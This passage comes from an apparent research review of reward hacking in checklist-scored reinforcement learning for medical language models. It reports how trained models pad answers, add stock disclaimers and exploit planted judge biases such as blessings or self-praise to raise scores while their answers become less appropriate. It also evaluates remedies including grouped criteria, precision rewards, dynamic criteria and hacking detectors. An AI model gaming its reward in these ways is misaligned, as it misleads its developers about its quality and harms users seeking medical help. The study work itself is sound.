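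Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Reporting only coverage would have made both models look improved.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained 4-billion-parameter model's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The first is that urgent advice should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from getting care. The second is that the reply should either ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or cover the likely possibilities.

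When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. It showed no early rise, unlike Gao and colleagues' curve, which rises before it falls. Training on this reward therefore seems to have lowered appropriateness almost from the start, so training for too long is not the whole problem.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time.

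| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard checklist reward | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| More weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

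The two weaker KL penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. The strongest penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The paper concludes that longer answers accompany the drop in appropriateness but do not cause it, because much shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. This test is not decisive, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the only setting in the table that restored appropriateness also made answers nearly as short as before training. Still, length is not the whole explanation, since another way of scoring the same checklists produced answers of 10,700 characters with an appropriateness of 36.7.

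To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate example answers supplied with RubricHub, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Training on the collection therefore does not always make a model worse. But each example was the best of six candidates by checklist score, so the model had good answers to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning it had to find high-scoring answers itself.

### How much of the harm depends on AI judges?

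Changing the judge did not remove the fall in appropriateness, but it changed the size of the fall considerably.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| Doubao-lite (same family as the training judge) | 78.0 | 69.8 | 8.2 |

Two of these judges also compared whole answers without a checklist. When they gave a clear verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 93.6%. For this comparison, too, they were instructed to consider unnecessary length.

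Physicians did not compare answers from before and after training in any of these studies. They wrote the criteria for appropriateness, and the researchers checked the AI judges against physicians' marks on other answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on HealthBench's general criteria was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. It was weakest on the criteria about how complex an answer should be, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. Those criteria matter a good deal when the trained model writes four times as much. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues matched medical experts about as well as experts usually match each other, but it was tested on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

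Physicians might mind the extra text more or less than the AI judges did. The clinicians in Liévin and colleagues' study liked the more thorough consultations that training produced, although the reward in that study penalised very long visits. It is fairly well established that training made these small models' answers worse, because different judges and criteria gave the same result, but how much worse a physician would consider them is unknown.

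### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that checklists reward models for including things but rarely penalise them for including the wrong things. They classified the criteria in 500 RubricHub checklists and found that presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including some fact, warning or style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, which may be one reason the harm was smaller there.

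Training raised the share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any answer without understanding the case.

Marking each criterion only as met or not met also treats a false statement like an omission. Suppose a checklist has three equal criteria. An answer that gets two right and makes a false claim about the third scores 2/3, while an answer that gets one right and says nothing about the others scores 1/3. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) give −1 for a false claim, so both answers score 1/3. This change raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4 and its average on six medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5. They trained each version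 only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to additive scoring, because points for minor advice can make up for missing the most important decision. Suppose a checklist gives 10 points for correct triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care) and 3 points for each of four pieces of general advice, for a total of 22. An answer with all the advice and no triage scores 12/22, or 0.55, while an answer with triage alone scores 10/22, or 0.45. If GRPO compares these two answers, it reinforces the one without triage.

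An answer that covers every point would score 1, so the formula does not reward leaving triage out. But some points are easier to learn than others. Suppose triage takes judgement, and training can raise the chance of getting it right only from 50% to 60%. That adds 0.045 to the average reward. Raising the chance of including one piece of stock advice from 10% to 90% adds 0.11, and the model can do the same for the other three pieces.

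In real checklists, the important decision can count for even less. One RubricHub checklist, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, so a criterion with a weight of 10 is worth about 4% of the reward.

Before any training, the researchers also tested what raises the reward. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded the average change in reward on a 100-point scale.

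| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add unrequested but relevant content | +22.7 |
| Name a checklist item without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

The last three changes are about the size of the judge's random variation. A model could therefore delete the key advice, name one more item and probably still gain about 6 points. These results fit both explanations, because a penalty for needless tests would change one row and a scoring rule that required the key advice would change another.

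Ryu and colleagues tested the missing-penalties explanation by adding penalties. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model rose from 3.1% to only 8.5% when they increased the weight of absence-based criteria, and to 4.3% when they added two general criteria, one for factual correctness and one for including nothing unnecessary. These small gains seem to be weak evidence against the explanation, because both changes kept additive scoring. The model could still make up for a failed criterion by meeting several easier ones, just as it could dilute a few false claims with trivial true ones.

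*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the other explanation, additive scoring, by keeping every criterion word for word and changing only how the marks were combined. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 36.7. When the criteria were grouped and a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Each change recovered about a third of the loss, so additive scoring seems to cause part of the harm.

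The same paper also contains good evidence that missing penalties are the cause, although the researchers argue for the other explanation. They kept additive scoring but added one criterion, which requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave it between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. The large weight may be why this criterion helped more than the two that Ryu and colleagues added. The result probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the criterion rewards nearly the same qualities that the physicians' criteria measure.

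The two explanations are compatible. Without penalties, extra material does not lower the score, and additive scoring lets the points it earns make up for a missing decision. But additive scoring is not always harmful. When the researchers used it to train models on creative and professional writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points on a related measure, and they could not explain why.

Combining the overall mark with the added criterion raised appropriateness on the medical questions to 44.1, which is 18 points higher than with the standard reward but still 10 points below the untrained model.

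## What limits reward hacking, and how well does it work?

Some remedies for reward hacking change what earns the reward, while others limit how long the policy trains on it or how far the policy can move from its starting point. Nearly all the evidence on how well they work comes from AI judges and automatic scores, and most of the models tested are small. A demanding but fair test is whether the model's answers are better after this training than before it.

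### Grouping criteria that belong together

The researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* call their remedy ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a case, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause. This is a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is

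R = Σ Wₖsₖ / Σ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k. The verdict sₖ is 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group and the failure clause does not apply, and 0 otherwise.

In the checklist example, correct triage earns 10 points and each of four pieces of general advice earns 3. These items could be split into two groups, one with triage and two pieces of advice, worth 16 points, and one with the other two pieces, worth 6.

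| Answer | Additive score | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|
| All four pieces of advice, no triage | 12/22 | 6/22 |
| Triage and the two pieces in its group | 16/22 | 16/22 |
| Triage alone | 10/22 | 0 |

The answer without triage loses half its reward, but it still scores higher than the answer with only triage, which now earns nothing. Grouping protects a decision only if its group contains nothing that a good answer could reasonably omit. ProRubric's groups don't always meet this condition. For the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the group for recognising the emergency is worth 59 of 233 points, but an answer that recognises the emergency still fails the group if it doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking.

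Grouping increases the reward for improving triage. Once the model reliably gives the two pieces of advice in the triage group, raising its chance of correct triage from 50% to 60% adds 0.073 to the average reward, compared with 0.045 under additive scoring.

The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's appropriateness (on physicians' general criteria) and coverage (on the criteria for each conversation).

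| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with an added criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

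ProRubric beats additive scoring on both measures, but its answers are much less appropriate than the untrained model's. The researchers argue that the untrained model scores well on appropriateness by giving conservative answers that fail most of the other requirements, so meeting more of those requirements means losing some appropriateness.

The ProRubric model lost a lot of appropriateness (17 points) for a gain of 8 points in coverage, and it still earns only about a third of the available coverage points. The trade-off also seems avoidable, because the model that imitated RubricHub's example answers became more appropriate than the untrained one and scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7). However, imitation lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric kept it at 65.1%. The drop from imitation was only 1.2 points with an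 8-billion-parameter model.

Two language models also judged whole answers without a checklist. When they gave a clear verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model's answers about two thirds of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's 80% of the time.

Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts, so strictness does not explain the gain. The gain seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Extra material still raises the score, because the group scores are added together. In the researchers' test of edited answers, adding a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points out of 100, but deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2.

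ProRubric also delayed the harm more than it prevented it. With ProRubric, the model's appropriateness score was still 50.3 after 50 steps, when most of the harm from additive scoring had already occurred, but it fell to 35.3 by step 300.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

A checklist score measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of the answer that is worth including. Their reward, called FORK, works as follows:

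1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, the sentences that helped to meet it share one credit equally. Three sentences that make the same point get a third each.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer.
4. The judge separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.

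Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. With R as the checklist score, the reward is

r = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Here β sets how much coverage counts relative to precision and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 1, the formula gives the ordinary F1 score.

Suppose an answer earns half the checklist's points in ten sentences, eight of them necessary and correct. Its reward is 0.62. If the model adds 20 sentences, only two of them necessary and correct, and coverage rises from 0.5 to 0.6, precision drops to 0.33 and the reward to 0.43. A reward based on coverage alone would be higher for the longer answer. The length-controlled version of GREEN penalises extra length regardless of content, whereas FORK penalises only sentences that are unnecessary or wrong.

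Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the answers and compared them with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Characters per answer | Preferred to untrained, RubricHub (%) | Preferred to untrained, HealthBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
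| Checklist | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Checklist with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6 | 22.1 |
| Judge's preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 | 74.1 |

Unlike ProRubric, FORK produces answers that the judge prefers to the untrained model's. Its recall on RubricHub is about 3 points lower than the checklist reward's, but setting β to 1.25 recovers the loss while keeping precision at 49.0. When the judge was given different instructions, the FORK model still won 84.8% of comparisons on RubricHub and 88.6% on HealthBench.

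The improvement is mainly in completeness and safety. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.83 before training to 5.73, and safety from 5.46 to 6.06. Factual correctness barely changed, ending at 4.81. FORK therefore prevented the loss of accuracy that the checklist reward caused, but did not make the model more accurate.

A model trained with a much simpler reward, based only on whether a judge prefers its answer to the untrained model's, won almost as often. Its high win rate is less surprising because that reward closely resembles the test. Its answers also covered less of the checklist.

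Deciding which sentences are necessary is the least reliable step. When the judge used in training decided this directly, its verdicts correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Sharing credit between sentences seems to help. In a test on 40 answers, Ryu and colleagues could delete the least necessary 40% of sentences with almost no loss of recall.

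But FORK treats content as necessary only if the checklist requires it. If no criterion mentions a dangerous drug interaction, a correct warning about it counts against the answer, like an irrelevant sentence, whereas an ordinary checklist reward would neither reward nor penalise it. FORK could therefore make gaps in a medical checklist more harmful, and a comparison of average quality might not reveal this.

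### Criteria that change during training

The developers of *Baichuan-M3* try to close such gaps as they appear. They blame reward hacking in their previous model on criteria written from the question alone, which stay fixed while the policy learns to exploit them. The new model has a core set of this kind and a dynamic set that also takes the model's own past answers into account. New criteria go through three steps:

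1. The developers look for answers that score highly but have hidden flaws.
2. A language model analyses these answers and drafts criteria against the flaws.
3. Medical experts check that each draft is clear enough to judge and puts safety first.

Even a valid criterion enters the dynamic set only if the model breaks it often. It leaves once violations have stayed close to zero for several passes through the data, so that easy points do not dilute the reward. For example, if the model opened every answer with a stock disclaimer, a criterion against this would enter the set, then leave once the model had almost stopped doing it. After that, nothing would discourage the disclaimer until it became common enough for the criterion to return.

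The developers tested the step penalties for consultations, the gated penalty for false claims and the method of merging several models into one, but they did not isolate the effect of changing the criteria.

The closest evidence comes from Ryu and colleagues, who tested a method that adds criteria at every training step by comparing the policy's answers with the untrained model's. As the table above shows, it raised the share of wins on RubricHub from 3.1% to only 10.6%. That method has no expert review and keeps the additive score, so Baichuan-M3's version may work better. New criteria can also do worse than fixed ones. When Ryu and colleagues measured precision with criteria rewritten at every step, the model won 14.3% of comparisons, against 44.0% with two fixed criteria, necessity and correctness.

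### One group of criteria at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) group HealthBench's criteria into completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training rewards only one group instead of adding all the criteria together, so during the accuracy stage a model cannot make up for errors by being thorough.

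Four models were trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 1,000, with five runs each. Alternating between rewards beat summing them every time, but by small margins. Alternating raised the score from 0.690 to 0.716 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.750 to 0.761 for the 8-billion one, and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the 14-billion one.

Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to a wider spread of rewards, which they argue gives the policy a clearer signal. Averaging several imperfectly related scores narrows the spread, and in their measurements the variance among answers to the same prompt was 0.10 for the summed reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for single groups. Their explanation is doubtful because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the overall spread. A narrow spread would matter if the judge's random errors made up a larger part of it, but averaging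 reduces those errors too.

The method also limits trade-offs only between groups of criteria, so if triage and the four pieces of advice all count as completeness, the answer without triage still scores higher during that stage. While the model trains on completeness, nothing in the reward prevents it from becoming less accurate. This may be one reason the order of the groups affected the results. Lan and colleagues added a search for a good order because of that effect. Since the scores come from the same kind of checklist as the reward, they can't show whether the answers improved in ways the checklists miss.

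### Knowing when to stop

A developer who keeps the usual reward could still limit the harm by stopping training early. The reward doesn't show when the harm begins, and having a panel of strong models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalisation gap, which requires only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, they put the checklist into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the checklist:

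Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, checklist)]

Each log-probability is an average per token. If it is −1.0 without the checklist and −0.8 with it, Δ is −0.2. Δ is normally negative because the policy is more likely to write these answers when the checklist is in its prompt. As the policy learns to write that way without the checklist, Δ moves towards zero. If Δ stops rising while the judge's score continues to climb, the policy may be learning to raise its score without meeting more of the criteria.

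In four training runs, two on medical questions and two on science, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, though larger models showed the same pattern.

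The gap can reveal a weak judge but not a bad checklist, because Δ and the panel's reward both depend on the same criteria. With the strong judge, Δ rose until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have kept training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it did not see the checklist. Stopping early also helps little when most of the harm occurs near the start of training, as it can with additive scoring.

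Another approach is to look for the trick itself. To test detectors, the researchers behind *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* plant a known bias in the judge:

biased score = normal score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise of itself, and 0 otherwise. Because they record the normal score separately, they can tell when the policy starts to collect the bonus. On HealthBench prompts, it began to exploit blessings around step 68, certain words around step 91 and self-praise around step 460. Features that already tended to appear in good answers caught on sooner. The damage could be large, since the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

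The detector is a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training log. It has access to the questions, checklists, answers and total scores, but not the separate normal score. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes what the reward hack might be, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it spread.

The detector found the start of hacking in all six runs where it occurred, with an average error of 20 steps. On the three HealthBench runs, the error was 5 to 7 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed all three HealthBench runs. A single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, but the problem becomes visible when nearly all the high-scoring answers end that way.

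These planted tricks are easier to find than most real ones, because each run had only one and a program could count it. Answers that grow longer while the triage advice moves further down would be harder to classify as a trick. The detector does not repair the reward, but the researchers suggest using its findings to improve it, which would suit a system like Baichuan-M3's that can add criteria during training.

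### Holding the policy back

A KL penalty limits hacking of any kind, whether or not anyone has identified the trick, but it also limits useful learning. REVA-PO, the method that Guo and colleagues used for X-ray reports, tries to avoid this by giving each report its own penalty weight:

βᵢ = β_base − (β_base − β_min) · Hᵢ if the report scores above its group's average
βᵢ = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · Hᵢ if it scores below

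Hᵢ measures how uncertain the reference model is about each next word of the report, scaled from 0 for the least uncertain report in the group to 1 for the most uncertain. With illustrative weights of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, a good report that the reference model is very uncertain about gets a penalty weight of 0.05, while an equally uncertain poor report gets 0.12. The lower weight gives the policy more room to explore where exploring leads to good reports.

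The method uses the reward, here BLEU-4, to decide whether a report is good. A report that exploits the reward also scores above average, so the method would relax the penalty when reward hacking succeeds. It addresses unstable training more than reward hacking.

The resets to the best validated version offer better protection, because they can discard a policy that raised BLEU-4 at the expense of the other measures in the validation score. The reference model is reset to the same version. Guo and colleagues contrast this with letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, which would gradually build any hacking into the reference. But a reset removes only faults that the validation score penalises. Each reset also returns the KL divergence to zero, because it is now measured from the new reference model, so the policy can move far from the original model over several resets.

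The full system improved on the best earlier results by 5.1% in BLEU-4 on MIMIC-CXR and by 4.5% in CheXpert F1. These gains also reflect its starting model and its disease classifier, so they are weak evidence that the adaptive penalty helps.

With additively scored checklist rewards, a stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only once the model had nearly stopped learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports more encouraging results for ProRubric with the same penalties. Each cell gives appropriateness, then coverage. The untrained model scored 54.1 for appropriateness and 26.6 for coverage.

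| KL coefficient | Additive scoring | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost 6 points of appropriateness. Additive scoring with the same penalty lost 26 points of appropriateness and gained almost no coverage. A KL penalty therefore seems to work better alongside an improved reward than as a substitute for one.

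| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Minor points make up for a missed decision | Appropriateness of 36.8, against 26.0 with additive scoring | The untrained model scores 54.1, and points still add up across groups |
| Precision combined with coverage | Padding and false statements | Judge prefers the answers to the untrained model's 68% of the time, against 3% with the checklist alone | Useful content missing from the checklist lowers the reward |
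| Criteria that change during training | Flaws that the original criteria missed | No isolated test of the version with expert review; a small gain from an automatic version | Someone has to notice the flaw first |
| Alternating between groups of criteria | Easy criteria hide failure on hard ones | HealthBench gains of 0.011 to 0.026 | The test uses the same kind of checklist as the reward |
| Self-internalisation gap | Training too long against a weak judge | Peaks within 100 steps of the panel's reward | Gives no warning when the checklist is at fault |
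| Agent that reads training logs | Unnoticed exploitation of a judge's bias | Finds the start of hacking in six out of six runs | Tested on single planted biases, and does not repair the reward |
| Adaptive KL penalty and resets | Unstable training and drift | Better X-ray report scores for the full system | Relaxes the penalty for reports that exploit the reward |
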